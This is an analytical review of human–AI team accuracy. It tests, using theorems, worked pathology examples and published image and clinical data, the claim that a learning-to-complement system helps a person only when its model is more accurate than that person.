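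The mixed pair beat both same-kind pairs only in a fairly narrow band where the human and the network had similar accuracy, as the theory predicts. Steyvers and colleagues drew the predicted band using correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for two humans and 0.71 for two networks. With these values, the band in the pathologist's example would run from 79.8% to 93.0%. Its upper limit is higher than before mainly because the mixed correlation is 0.33 instead of 0.4, which makes the person more useful to a strong model.

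Pairing a person with AlexNet, a weak classifier on these images, did not always beat pairing two people. Stronger networks were better partners, in some cases even when they were less accurate than the person. The researchers conclude that an algorithm can be worth adding before it reaches human accuracy, and that people can still be useful when the algorithm is more accurate than they are.

The experiment supports the band's general shape more firmly than its exact edges. The correlations used to predict the band came from the same data that the researchers compared it with. The 320 comparisons also overlap heavily because they contain only 80 different human–network combinations and four sets of human pairs, one for each level of distortion. The theorem assumes that the two networks in a pair are equally accurate, but each pair consisted of different networks, whose accuracy often differed.

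### Which information the combination needs

The theorem assumes that the combination has the partners' scores, so Steyvers and colleagues also measured how much accuracy it loses with less information. They removed three things, separately and together: the participants' confidence ratings, the networks' probabilities (leaving only each network's top label), and the component that corrects for errors on particular classes. They averaged the results over the five networks.

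| Human ratings | Network probabilities | Class-specific correction | Accuracy, lightest distortion | Accuracy, heaviest distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 92.7% | 72.2% |
| No | Yes | No | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Yes | No | No | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| No | No | Yes | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| No | No | No | 89.5% | 63.6% |

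Together, the network's probabilities for all 16 labels, the human ratings and the class-specific correction added 3.8 points on the clearest images and 11.2 on the most distorted. In a statistical analysis across all four distortion levels, the probabilities raised the odds of a correct joint answer by about 29%, while the ratings and the correction each raised them by about 11%.

The three kinds of information partly replace one another. On the most distorted images, people's confidence ratings added 5.0 points when the combination had neither of the other two kinds, but only 1.0 point when it had both. Asking people how sure they are takes little effort, but it helps most when the network supplies only a label.

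Yáñez and colleagues got a different result from the same photographs. When they removed confidence from their regression, human–network teams did no worse, and network-only teams did slightly better. One reason may be that the regression never uses a network's full list of 16 probabilities, so removing confidence takes away less information. The effect of human ratings in the full Bayesian model was also only 0.5 to 1.0 points at the two distortion levels both papers examined, and a comparison of a few teams could easily miss an effect that small.

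Confidence mattered more in their neuroscience task, which involved 171 experts and three versions of the language model Llama 2. With confidence included, adding a human improved every team of one or more language models, even though the models were more accurate than the experts. Without it, adding a human did not reliably help.

### Beyond the original images

The five networks date from 2012 to 2017, and later image models are far more capable. ImageNet-16H is therefore useful for testing the theory, but it does not show whether a current model would fall inside the band. Determining that for a new system requires measuring its accuracy and its correlation with the people who would work with it.

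Data from other tasks suggest that the correlation pattern is common, though not universal. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined six data sets covering skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection, geopolitical forecasting and the prediction of criminal rearrest. It measured how much two decision-makers agreed beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. In five of the six data sets, two people agreed more with each other than a person did with the machine. In the rearrest data, human–machine agreement was slightly higher.

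Their method is simpler than a Bayesian combination. A person and a machine each give a yes-or-no answer, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy is

p_H² + 2·p_H·(1 − p_H)·p_M

where p_H is a person's accuracy and p_M the machine's. Either both people would be right, or only one would be and the machine settles the matter. Replacing p_M with p_H gives the accuracy of a majority vote among three people, so the machine improves on the third person exactly when it is more accurate than that person. With people at 80% and a machine at 85%, for example, the method is right 91.2% of the time and the three-person vote 89.6%.

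Berger and colleagues then allowed for correlated errors and found the same effect as the correlated-score theorem. When people's answers correlate strongly with each other and only weakly with the machine's, adding a machine that is less accurate than the people can still be better than adding a third person. When all the correlations are high, the method cannot beat both the three-person vote and the machine alone.

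In all six data sets the method beat the three-person vote, by between 2.3 and 10.4 points, but was less accurate than the machine alone. Their model predicted this from the measured accuracies and correlations. The method gives the machine one vote regardless of its confidence in a particular case or how much more accurate it is than the people. A weighted combination could use both, so these results do not show that the people had nothing to add to the machine.

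## Must the model be more accurate than the human for the pair to beat the human?

The accuracy band applies to human–AI pairs that have to beat two humans and two models. Pitawela and colleagues consider the easier target of beating the human alone, and claim that a learning-to-complement (L2C) system reaches it only if the model is more accurate than the human. This is exactly true when the system receives only a label from each partner and the two possible classes are alike in every respect. If the system also has the model's confidence, or information about which of the model's labels to trust, a model less accurate than the human can still improve the joint answer.

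### When each partner gives only a label

Suppose that serrated growths and adenomas are equally common, and that both partners' errors are symmetric, so neither class is harder than the other. Every patch falls into one of four groups:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | p₁₁ | p₁₀ |
| Human wrong | p₀₁ | p₀₀ |

The human's accuracy is p₁₁ + p₁₀ and the model's is p₁₁ + p₀₁.

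The system receives the two labels but not the group. If the labels agree, both are right or both are wrong, and the label they agree on is correct in a fraction p₁₁ of all cases. Keeping that label is better than switching to the other one whenever the two accuracies add up to more than 100%, because their sum equals 1 + p₁₁ − p₀₀.

If the labels disagree, exactly one is right, since there are only two classes. By symmetry, "she says adenoma, the model says serrated" reveals no more about who is right than the reverse does. The system can therefore do no better than back the same partner in every disagreement. Backing the human adds p₁₀ to the joint accuracy, and backing the model adds p₀₁. The best achievable accuracy is

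p₁₁ + max(p₁₀, p₀₁) = max(human accuracy, model accuracy)

If a pathologist is right 80% of the time, adding a model that is right 70% of the time does not improve joint accuracy. A model that is right 85% of the time raises joint accuracy to 85%, but only because the system then always uses the model's answer. The result holds however their errors are related, because the proof does not assume independence. Even if the 70% model were right on every patch the pathologist got wrong, the system could not distinguish those patches from the others on which the two disagree.

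Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, similarly conclude that in symmetric two-class tasks, a team can beat its better member only if confidence is informative. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, cite a related theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg showing that a rule based only on the partners' overall accuracies cannot in general beat both partners.

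### When some labels deserve more trust than others

This proof depends heavily on symmetry. Suppose the two classes are now cancer and benign, still equally common, and the pathologist is right 80% of the time on each. The model labels 45% of cancers and 5% of benign patches "cancer", so it is right on 45% of cancers and 95% of benign patches, or 70% overall.

The model misses most cancers but rarely labels a benign patch as cancer. Its "cancer" label is nine times as likely on a cancer as on a benign patch, while the pathologist's label gives odds of only 4 to 1. The system should therefore accept the model's "cancer" labels and use the pathologist's label otherwise.

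If the partners' errors are independent within each class, the pair correctly classifies 165 of 200 patches (82.5%) when 100 are cancerous and 100 are benign, even though the model is ten points less accurate than the pathologist and supplies only labels. Of the 100 cancerous patches, the model flags 45 and the pathologist finds 80% of the other 55, for a total of 89 correct. Of the 100 benign patches, the model wrongly flags 5 and the pathologist clears 80% of the other 95, for a total of 76 correct.

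Unequal class frequencies can have the same effect. Suppose one partner is 80% accurate on both classes and the other is 70% accurate on both, but 70% of the patches are benign. The best rule is then to answer "cancer" only if both partners do, which gives an accuracy of 82.6%.

In practice, a system has to learn such patterns from data. Kerrigan and colleagues tested a labels-only version of their method, which discarded the model's probabilities and estimated a confusion matrix for each partner. This version failed to learn an effective combination on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs in ten classes with labels from many people. It succeeded on the distorted photographs of ImageNet-16H with one network, VGG-19, but only after many labelled cases.

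### When the model is surer of some cases than others

Confidence gives a weaker model a more general way to help. In the earlier example with two symmetric classes, the pathologist is 80% accurate and the model is 70% accurate. Suppose the model is highly confident on 40% of the patches and right on 95% of those. These patches contribute 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, or 38 percentage points, to its overall accuracy of 70%. The other 60% of patches contribute the remaining 32 points, so the model's accuracy on them is 0.32 / 0.60, or about 53%.

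If the pathologist's errors are independent of the model's confidence and errors, she is right 80% of the time in both groups. The system should follow the more accurate partner in each:

| Model's confidence | Share of patches | Model right | Pathologist right | Partner to follow | Correct joint answers, as a share of all patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 95% | 80% | Model | 38% |
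| Low | 60% | 53% | 80% | Pathologist | 48% |
| All patches | 100% | 70% | 80% | | 86% |

The pair reaches 86%, six points above the pathologist and sixteen above the model. If the model gave the same 70% confidence to every patch, the system would never overrule her, and the pair would stay at 80%.

Independence is essential to this gain. Suppose the patches that are easy for the model are also easy for her, so that she is right on 95% of them and on 70% of the rest. Her overall accuracy is still 80%, and the model's is unchanged. But the model is now no more reliable than she is on the easy patches and less reliable on the others, so the pair gains nothing.

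Kerrigan and colleagues prove a general result that explains the 86%. They define a partner's confidence ratio as the odds of the true class under that partner's output. With two classes, the combined prediction is correct exactly when the product of the two partners' ratios is greater than 1. With more classes, it is correct at least as often as the product is greater than 1.

The pathologist's ratio is 4 when she is right and 1/4 when she is wrong. When she is right, the pair therefore errs only if the model gives the true class a probability below 20%, which happens when the model is confident and wrong. The model is confident and wrong on 2% of patches, and she is right on 80% of those, so the system turns her correct answer into an error on 1.6% of all patches. When she is wrong, the pair is right only if the model gives the true class a probability above 80%. That happens on 38% of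 patches, and she is wrong on 20% of those, so the system corrects her on 7.6% of all patches. Subtracting the 1.6% from the 7.6% gives the six-point gain.

### How much the model's confidence is worth

Real confidence scores vary continuously instead of falling into two groups. Li and Steyvers (2025) calculated the gain for continuous scores in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They use "metacognitive sensitivity" to mean how well a partner's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They assume that, on a log-odds scale, the model's confidence follows one bell curve when the model is right and another of the same width when it is wrong. They measure sensitivity by the distance s between the two centres, in standard deviations.

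In the simplest version, the human has the same chance h of being right on every case and the model has accuracy m. The system follows the model once its confidence passes the point at which its chance of being right equals h, and follows the human below that point. The joint accuracy is

A = h · [m·Φ(r) + (1 − m)·Φ(r + s)] + m · [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit h − logit m) / s − s/2

Logit p is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. Φ(r) is the share of the model's right answers that fall below the switching point, and Φ(r + s) is the corresponding share of its wrong answers. The first term of A covers the cases in which the human's answer stands and is right, and the second covers those in which the model's answer replaces or confirms the human's and is right.

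For a human who is right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Model's accuracy | Separation s | Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 64% | 80.6% |
| 70% | 1 | 76% | 83.2% |
| 70% | 2 | 92% | 88.3% |
| 60% | 2 | 92% | 86.2% |
| 85% | 0.5 | 64% | 86.0% |

All five models help, and four of them are less accurate than the human. The last two rows also show that overall accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a model. The 60% model, whose confidence is very informative, helps slightly more than the 85% model, whose confidence is not. L2CU's entry condition compares only the two accuracies, so this person would meet it with the 85% model but not with the 60% one.

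Li and Steyvers tested their theory on ImageNet-16H. They paired 20 versions of the five networks with individual participants, which gave 4,000 pairs. For each image, they used the answer of the partner whose stated confidence had corresponded to higher accuracy. Predicted and observed joint accuracy correlated at 0.92. Among humans of the same accuracy, those with more informative confidence produced more accurate pairs, and the same was true of networks. However, they measured how confidence related to accuracy on the same images they used to score the pairs, so the observed joint accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

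*Beyond Accuracy* found a similar pattern when people, rather than a formula, combined the two answers. The team's result relative to that of its better member rose by about two points for each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that the AI had higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one.

### Less accurate networks that reduced people's errors

Kerrigan and colleagues measured what happened when real people worked with less accurate networks. Their two headline examples both contradict the disputed claim:

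| Photographs | Network | Person's error rate | Network's error rate | Pair's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-164 | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H | VGG-19 | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

In both cases the network made more errors than the person, yet combining the two removed more than a third of the person's errors. The researchers used the confusion-matrix method to fit each combination on 70% of the images they had set aside, and measured its errors on the other 30%. They conclude that the method improves a person's accuracy "even when the model is less accurate than the human".

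These are strong counterexamples to the rule that the model must always be more accurate than the human, but they do not show how large the gain would be in other settings. The participants were online workers, and an expert who makes very few mistakes leaves much less to correct.

It also mattered that the model's partner was human. When the researchers replaced the person with a second model that supplied only labels, the combination often failed to beat the better model. They suspect the two models' errors were too similar.

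### When the partners' scores are correlated

The correlated-score model allows for overlapping errors. Steyvers and colleagues used it to prove a theorem that only compares pairs with other pairs, but a few lines of algebra are enough to compare a mixed pair with one human using their formula for the mixed pair.

With a_H/σ and a_M/σ as the partners' signal strengths and ρ as their latent correlation, the squared strength of the pair is

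r_HM² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ·a_H·a_M) / (σ²(1 − ρ²))

The human alone has r_H² = a_H²/σ². Writing this over the same denominator and subtracting gives

r_HM² − r_H² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ·a_H·a_M − a_H²(1 − ρ²)) / (σ²(1 − ρ²))

The two a_H² terms cancel, which leaves a perfect square:

r_HM² − r_H² = (a_M − ρ·a_H)² / (σ²(1 − ρ²))

Because a square cannot be negative and accuracy always rises with r, the pair is at least as accurate as the human for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. The two are equally accurate only if a_M = ρ·a_H, so the pair can beat the human even if a_M is not larger than a_H.

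At a_M = ρ·a_H, the model's scores are equivalent to the human's scores multiplied by ρ, with random noise added, so they contain no new evidence about the true label. A stronger model's scores do contain new evidence, even if the model is much weaker than the human.

The pathologist in the running example is right 85.6% of the time on two classes, with a signal strength of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.4 with the model. The model adds nothing if its own signal strength is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, which means that it is 66.4% accurate. The 76.0% model has a signal strength of 1.0, so the gain in r² is

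(1.0 − 0.6)² / (1 − 0.16) = 0.16 / 0.84 = 0.190

This raises r² from 2.25 to 2.44 and the joint accuracy from 85.6% to 86.5%. Two such pathologists would reach 87.5%, so the model improves on one pathologist working alone but adds less than a second pathologist would. A second pathologist is therefore the better choice when one is available, and the model is still worth adding when the only alternative is to do without it.

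The gain is small here partly because it grows with the square of the distance from the point where the model adds nothing. A model with a signal strength of 0.8, or 71.4% accuracy, is half as far from that point as the 76.0% model, so it increases r² by only a quarter as much. The joint accuracy is then 85.8%.

The accuracy at which the model adds nothing depends heavily on the correlation:

| Latent correlation ρ | Accuracy at which a model adds nothing to the 85.6% pathologist |
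|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | 66.4% |
| 0.7 | 77.1% |
| 0.9 | 83.0% |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 85.6% |

Below these values the formula again gives a gain, but only by subtracting part of the model's scores, which has little practical value. If the system may only add evidence, the model's accuracy must exceed the figure in the table. Pitawela and colleagues' condition is thus the limiting case in which the partners' scores share all their random error. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 for a person and a network, which is far from that limit.

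### What the derivation assumes

The guarantee of no loss applies to an ideal Bayesian combination, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also notes. A real system must estimate the signal strengths and the correlation from limited data, and errors in those estimates can outweigh a small theoretical gain.

The derivation also assumes that the system has the pathologist's exact scores. If she gives only a label while the model still gives its scores, the 76.0% model raises the joint accuracy to about 85.8% instead of 86.5%. If both give only labels, the joint accuracy stays at 85.6%, as the labels-only proof requires. The disputed claim therefore gets closer to true as the system receives less information.

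Even an outstanding expert could gain in principle. In a two-class task, again with a correlation of 0.4, a model with 98% accuracy would cut the error rate of an expert with 99.6% accuracy from 0.4% to about 0.2% if the parameters were perfectly known. The gain is so small that errors in estimating the parameters could easily turn it into a loss.

Guo and colleagues propose a much stricter limit. They claim that above a critical error correlation, about 0.8 for two partners who are each 80% accurate, no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better member. Their model also uses normally distributed scores, and the formula above contradicts their claim. For two equally strong partners, r is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times the strength of one, so the pair gains whenever the latent correlation ρ is below 1. Two partners who are each 85.6% accurate would still reach 85.9% together at a latent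 correlation of 0.95.

Steyvers and colleagues write that an algorithm less accurate than humans "can still lead to increased accuracy in combined hybrid predictions", so they do not support the condition that Pitawela and colleagues attribute to them. In a 2022 UC Irvine statement about the study, Steyvers said that humans can improve an AI's predictions when they are somewhat less accurate than the AI, "and vice versa".

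### Which of the person's answers the system changes

Campagner and colleagues consider tasks with two possible answers, and make no assumptions about bell curves, confidence or correlation. For each case, they use three digits to record whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For example, 011 means that the person was wrong but the AI and the final decision were right.

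Suppose the final decision always keeps an answer that both partners share, a property that Campagner and colleagues call Agreement. The final decision can then differ from the person's answer only when it follows the AI in a disagreement. Each such change either corrects a mistake (011) or spoils a right answer (100), so

team accuracy − human accuracy = P(011) − P(100)

In the confidence example, this is 7.6% − 1.6%, which gives the same six points. By the same reasoning, the team's advantage over the AI comes from the disagreements in which the final decision follows the person:

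team accuracy − AI accuracy = P(101) − P(010)

Campagner and colleagues name the conditions that make these differences positive. Algorithmic Correction means that P(011) is greater than P(100), so when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the AI is usually right. Human Correction means that P(101) is greater than P(010), so when the decision follows the person against the AI, the person is usually right. Their first theorem shows that, under Agreement, a team outperforms its better member if and only if both conditions hold.

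If the person is more accurate than the AI, Algorithmic Correction alone determines whether the team outperforms both. When the condition holds, the team is more accurate than the person, and therefore more accurate than the AI. A less accurate AI can satisfy the condition as long as the system sides with the AI over the person mainly on cases where the AI is right. Pitawela and colleagues, however, expect no improvement when the person is the more accurate partner.

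With two classes, exactly one partner is right in every disagreement, so a system that improves on the human must overrule her mostly when the model is right. The model must therefore be more accurate than she is on the overruled cases. The disputed claim is wrong because it extends this requirement to all cases.

A further theorem covers pairs that sometimes reject an answer both partners gave. Such a pair beats its better member only if each of the two differences above exceeds P(110) − P(001), the net loss from rejecting shared answers. For the pair to beat the human alone, only the first difference has to exceed this loss.

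These theorems show where a gain comes from once the answers are known. Unlike the correlated-score model, they cannot predict the gain from the partners' accuracies and correlation, but researchers can check the theorems' conditions directly by counting.

### Evidence from seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues did such a count for seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. The last column covers the cases in which a clinician dropped their first answer for the AI's different one:

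| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Switches to the AI's answer: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46 / 21 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 12 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 174 / 141 |
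| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 827 / 540 |

Clinicians became more accurate in all seven studies, including the three in which the AI was less accurate than they were. Those three were also the only studies in which the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. The largest gain, about nine points, was on the spinal X-rays, where the AI was slightly less accurate than the orthopaedists.

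In the other four, Algorithmic Correction held but Human Correction failed. On the knee scans, for example, the radiologists kept their own answer against the AI's 440 times and were wrong 238 of those times. They were more accurate with the AI than alone, but would have done better still by accepting all of its answers.

The data are useful as counterexamples but not as a direct test of L2C systems, because the clinicians made the final decision. The X-ray study was small, with seven orthopaedists and twelve images, and some of the improvement may have come from looking at a case again. In the colorectal study, clinicians corrected 245 mistakes that the AI had also made and abandoned 173 right answers that the AI had supported. A system that always keeps an answer when the clinician and the AI agree could not have made either kind of change. Without these changes, there would still have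 been a gain of 2.7 points, rather than 3.4, with an AI that was four points less accurate than the clinicians.

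## What do learning-to-complement systems show about the condition?

The disputed condition compares a person's accuracy with a model's and treats the model's accuracy as fixed in advance. But the designers of a learning-to-complement (L2C) system choose what the model learns, and they can make it more useful to the person it works with but less accurate alone.

### Training a model for the team

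The usual way to build a human–AI team is to train the most accurate model possible and only then work out which cases to pass to a person. Wilder and colleagues trained the two parts together. Their system looks at a case x and decides whether to pay a cost c for a person's label h. If q(x) is 1 when the system asks and 0 when it does not, the aim is to maximise the average of

q(x) · [u(y, m(x, h)) − c] + (1 − q(x)) · u(y, m(x))

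where y is the true label, m is the system's answer, and u is the value of that answer, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ordinary training maximises u(y, m(x)) over all cases, as if nobody could ever be asked.

During training, q(x) can take any value between 0 and 1, and the system combines the two answers, weighting the person's by q(x) and the model's by 1 − q(x). Where q(x) is close to 1, the model's answer has little effect on the combined answer, so training barely penalizes its mistakes there. The model therefore improves mainly on the cases it will have to handle alone.

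Suppose, for example, that 60% of colon patches are clean and 40% are badly stained. A pathologist is right on 95% of the clean patches and 60% of the stained ones, or 81% overall. A small model can learn to label either kind of patch with 95% accuracy, but its accuracy on the other kind is then at most 50%.

| What the model learns | Model alone | Pathologist alone | Best hand-over between them |
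|---|---|---|---|
| Clean patches | 77% | 81% | 81% |
| Stained patches | 68% | 81% | 95% |

Ordinary training would favour the clean patches because they are more common, and the resulting model would not help the pathologist. The less accurate model raises the pair's accuracy by 14 points. L2CU's entry condition would exclude the pathologist in both cases.

Wilder and colleagues tested joint training on two tasks. In one, volunteers from the Galaxy Zoo project sorted images of galaxies into five classes. In the other, pathologists working under time pressure looked for breast cancer metastases in 127 slides of lymph nodes. The researchers measured total loss, which combines wrong answers with a penalty for asking people.

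Joint training helped most when the model was small. In one family of methods, which estimates how much a person's label is likely to improve the answer before asking for it, joint training cut the loss on galaxies by an average of 39% for single-layer networks and about 9% for two-layer ones. On the cancer slides, it cut the loss by an average of 4.5% for single-layer networks and almost nothing for the largest two-layer network. When the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, the gain for that largest network was 1.7%. If a model cannot avoid all errors, training has to prioritize which ones to avoid, and this choice matters more when some errors are worse than others.

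More than 68% of the pathologists' errors on the cancer slides fell in one group that made up just 10% of the slides. A separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained model made no errors there. The jointly trained model made more errors than the separately trained one on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. The total loss fell by only 2%, and with 127 slides some of the differences could be due to chance.

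Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how much separate training can lose. They studied learning to defer with two classes, using one model as the classifier and a second, the rejector, to decide when to defer. They measured each model's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which it can produce every possible pattern of labels. If d_C and d_R are the VC dimensions of the classifier and the rejector, the worst-case difference in error rate between separate and joint training lies between

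1 / (d_C + 1) and d_R / d_C

The upper limit assumes that designers choose the best model types with those dimensions. For a classifier with a dimension of 9, there is some task and some expert for which joint training lowers the error rate by at least ten percentage points. With a dimension of 99, the guaranteed reduction is only one point. A flexible classifier can learn the whole task, so it has less need to specialise.

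Separate training has an advantage when human labels are scarce, because the classifier can learn from every case with a known answer and only the rejector needs cases that the person has also labelled. Charusaie and colleagues tested this on small photographs with a simulated expert who labelled five classes perfectly and guessed on the other five. Separate training was more accurate when the expert had labelled only a small share of the images, and joint training had less of an advantage with larger classifiers.

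### Merging labels from several people

In the version of Wilder and colleagues' system that worked best, the system simply adopts the person's label whenever it asks for one. Later L2C systems merge that label with the model's output. LECOMH, which Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans*, introduced, has one network that decides how many people to ask and another that combines their labels with the model's probabilities. Its training minimises

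prediction error + λ · expected number of human labels

so a larger λ makes the system ask fewer people.

LECOMH can be trained without known true labels. It learns to predict a consensus label for each image, which a method called CROWDLAB estimates from the annotators' labels and a classifier's probabilities. Because the annotators' labels help determine the consensus and are also inputs to LECOMH, the system may learn to rely on people more than it should.

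*Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) introduces LECODU, which can also leave the model out. With three people available, it chooses among seven options: the model alone, the model with one to three people, or one to three people without the model.

LECODU's model alone was 82.4% accurate on the Chaoyang colon patches. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the three pathologists' accuracies as 88%, 91% and 99%. L2CU's paper lists LECODU's joint accuracy on Chaoyang as 99.0%. This does not prove that the weaker model helped, because LECODU can ask all three pathologists. At least two of them agreed on every test patch, so a majority vote would be 100% accurate if the majority label counts as the right answer.

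The 2024 paper on coverage constraints also describes it as standard to assume that experts "generally perform better than the AI classifier". Its system must let the model answer a minimum share of cases alone, because it would otherwise almost always involve an expert. Gustavo Carneiro co-wrote these three papers as well as L2CU. The entry condition therefore reverses an assumption behind closely related work.

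### How L2CU adapts to a new person

LECOMH and LECODU pick people at random from a pool and do not adapt to individuals. Pitawela and colleagues designed L2CU for people who join after training. It first sorts the annotators in the training data into profiles of people who make similar mistakes. For example, members of one profile might often mistake horses for deer.

The researchers find the profiles by taking 20 of each annotator's labels for every class and arranging them in a fixed order, which gives a list of 200 labels per annotator in a task with ten classes. A clustering algorithm then groups annotators with similar lists. The researchers choose the number of groups using the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separated and near 0 when they overlap. On CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labelled by 747 people, the score was 0.01, so the two profiles were barely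 distinct.

Each annotator labelled only some of the images, so L2CU fills the gaps with artificial labels. It estimates a confusion matrix for each profile and draws these labels from it. If members of a profile call 10% of horses deer, each artificial label for a horse has a 10% chance of being "deer". Adding one artificial label per image raised joint accuracy on CIFAR-10N from 61.5% to 98.0%, and adding five raised it to 98.9%.

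L2CU then trains a network with three parts for each profile. A base model converts the image into a score for every class, a label encoder converts the person's label into a second set of scores, and a decision model combines the two sets into the final probabilities. The network learns from examples when to rely on each partner, rather than applying Bayes' rule or estimating a correlation. When the researchers removed the encoder and the decision model, joint accuracy on CIFAR-10N fell to 70.5%, below the 83.6% that people achieved alone. A poor method of combination can therefore greatly reduce joint accuracy even when the model is accurate.

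For an image x, an artificial label ŷ and a consensus label ȳ, the training loss is

ℓ(ȳ, m(x, ŷ)) + λ · ℓ(ŷ, Tᵀ m(x, ŷ))

where m is the network's list of probabilities and ℓ is cross-entropy, which is small when the probabilities favour the given label. The first term rewards the network for predicting the consensus. In the second, the profile's confusion matrix converts the joint answer into a prediction of what the person would write, and the loss compares this with the label they gave. Here λ sets the weight of the second term, and 0.1 worked best.

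A new user labels a small validation set whose correct answers are already known, and a separate classifier matches the pattern of the user's labels to a profile. L2CU then applies its entry condition, using that profile's base model and the same images.

### The reported gains

All the admitted people whose results Pitawela and colleagues report became more accurate. Fashion-MNIST-H contains pictures of clothing, and the other three data sets are familiar from earlier examples:

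| Data | People in the results | Person alone | Joint answer | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 80 of 80 | 83.6% | 98.9% | 95.4% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10H | 2,022 of 2,571 | 94.0% | 99.3% | 93.9% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 182 of 183 | 66.2% | 87.8% | 75.8% | 7.3% |
| Chaoyang | 2 of 3 | 85.8% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 4.5% |

Some of these figures conflict. If the system made 4.5% of correct labels wrong on Chaoyang, joint accuracy could not have exceeded about 97%. There is a similar problem in a test of L2CU with a single profile on CIFAR-10H, where average accuracy reportedly fell from 94.0% to 91.1% even though 1,949 of the 2,022 people improved and the system made only 0.6% of correct labels wrong. These cannot all be correct, so it is unclear how much the profiles contribute.

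The paper also breaks the answers down by whether the person, the base model and the joint system were right, but only the CIFAR-10H breakdown agrees with the accuracies in the table above. The Fashion-MNIST-H breakdown implies that people alone were 88.8% accurate instead of 66.2%. If that were correct, a model with 77.1% accuracy would have raised their accuracy to 95.9%, which would refute the paper's own condition. The figures are too inconsistent to be evidence for or against the condition.

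The CIFAR-10H breakdown puts people at 94.0%, the base model at 97.1% and the joint answer at 99.3%, so the team beat its better member:

| Who was right | Share of images | Joint answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 91.35% | 91.35% |
| Only the model | 5.78% | 5.59% |
| Only the person | 2.65% | 2.26% |
| Neither | 0.22% | 0.05% |

When only the person was right, L2CU gave the right answer 85% of the time. A system that always followed the more accurate partner, the model, would have been wrong in all of those cases. L2CU had evidently learned something about when to rely on each partner, and it could do the same with a person who is more accurate than the model.

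### The people missing from the results

These gains cannot show that the model has to be more accurate than the person, because the entry condition removed the people whose results could test that claim. The CIFAR-10H results exclude 549 people who either did not complete the profiling or did not meet the entry condition. Pitawela and colleagues do not say how many fell into each group.

The correction rates give a rough idea of how the excluded people might have done. If h is a person's accuracy, A₊ the share of wrong labels that the system corrects and A₋ the share of right labels that it spoils, the person gains when

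(1 − h) · A₊ > h · A₋

The break-even accuracy is therefore A₊ / (A₊ + A₋). With the CIFAR-10H rates, this is 0.939 / 0.943, or about 99.6%. If those rates held for more accurate people, someone who is right 98% of the time alone would be right 99.5% of the time with the system. Yet the entry condition should exclude this person, because the base model was right only 97.1% of the time.

### Errors drawn at random

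That calculation is probably too optimistic for real people, because Pitawela and colleagues simulated the labels in their tests. They estimated how often each person confused one class with another and used those rates to draw a label for every test image. They warn that the simulated labels for Fashion-MNIST-H and Chaoyang may not fully resemble real ones, but they describe the same procedure for both CIFAR tests.

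A real person who calls 5% of horses deer probably does so mostly when the horse is blurred or partly hidden. The simulated person makes the same mistake on a random 5% of horses, including clear ones. A good model can easily correct mistakes on clear images, but it may make the same mistake itself on a blurred one.

The simulation therefore removes most of the overlap between human and model errors. On CIFAR-10H, both were wrong on 0.22% of images, close to the 0.17% expected if their errors were independent. If both had been wrong on 1.5% of images, a system that chose between their answers could not have exceeded 98.5% accuracy. Simulation can also hide human strengths, such as recognising an animal in a picture that confuses the model, but the missing overlap probably makes L2CU's gains look larger than they would be in use.

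The Chaoyang test is even less realistic. Its images come from the original test set, on which the three pathologists were unanimous, so all the mistakes in the experiment are artificial. The same three pathologists supplied the training labels, so the experiment did not test the system with people whose labels it had not seen.

### How often the entry test gets it wrong

Even if the condition were true, the validation set would be too small to apply it reliably. It contains 200 images for the ten-class tasks and 80 for Chaoyang. If a person and a model are both 97% accurate and make unrelated errors, the difference between their scores on 200 images has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. With 80 images and 90% accuracy, it is about 4.7 points.

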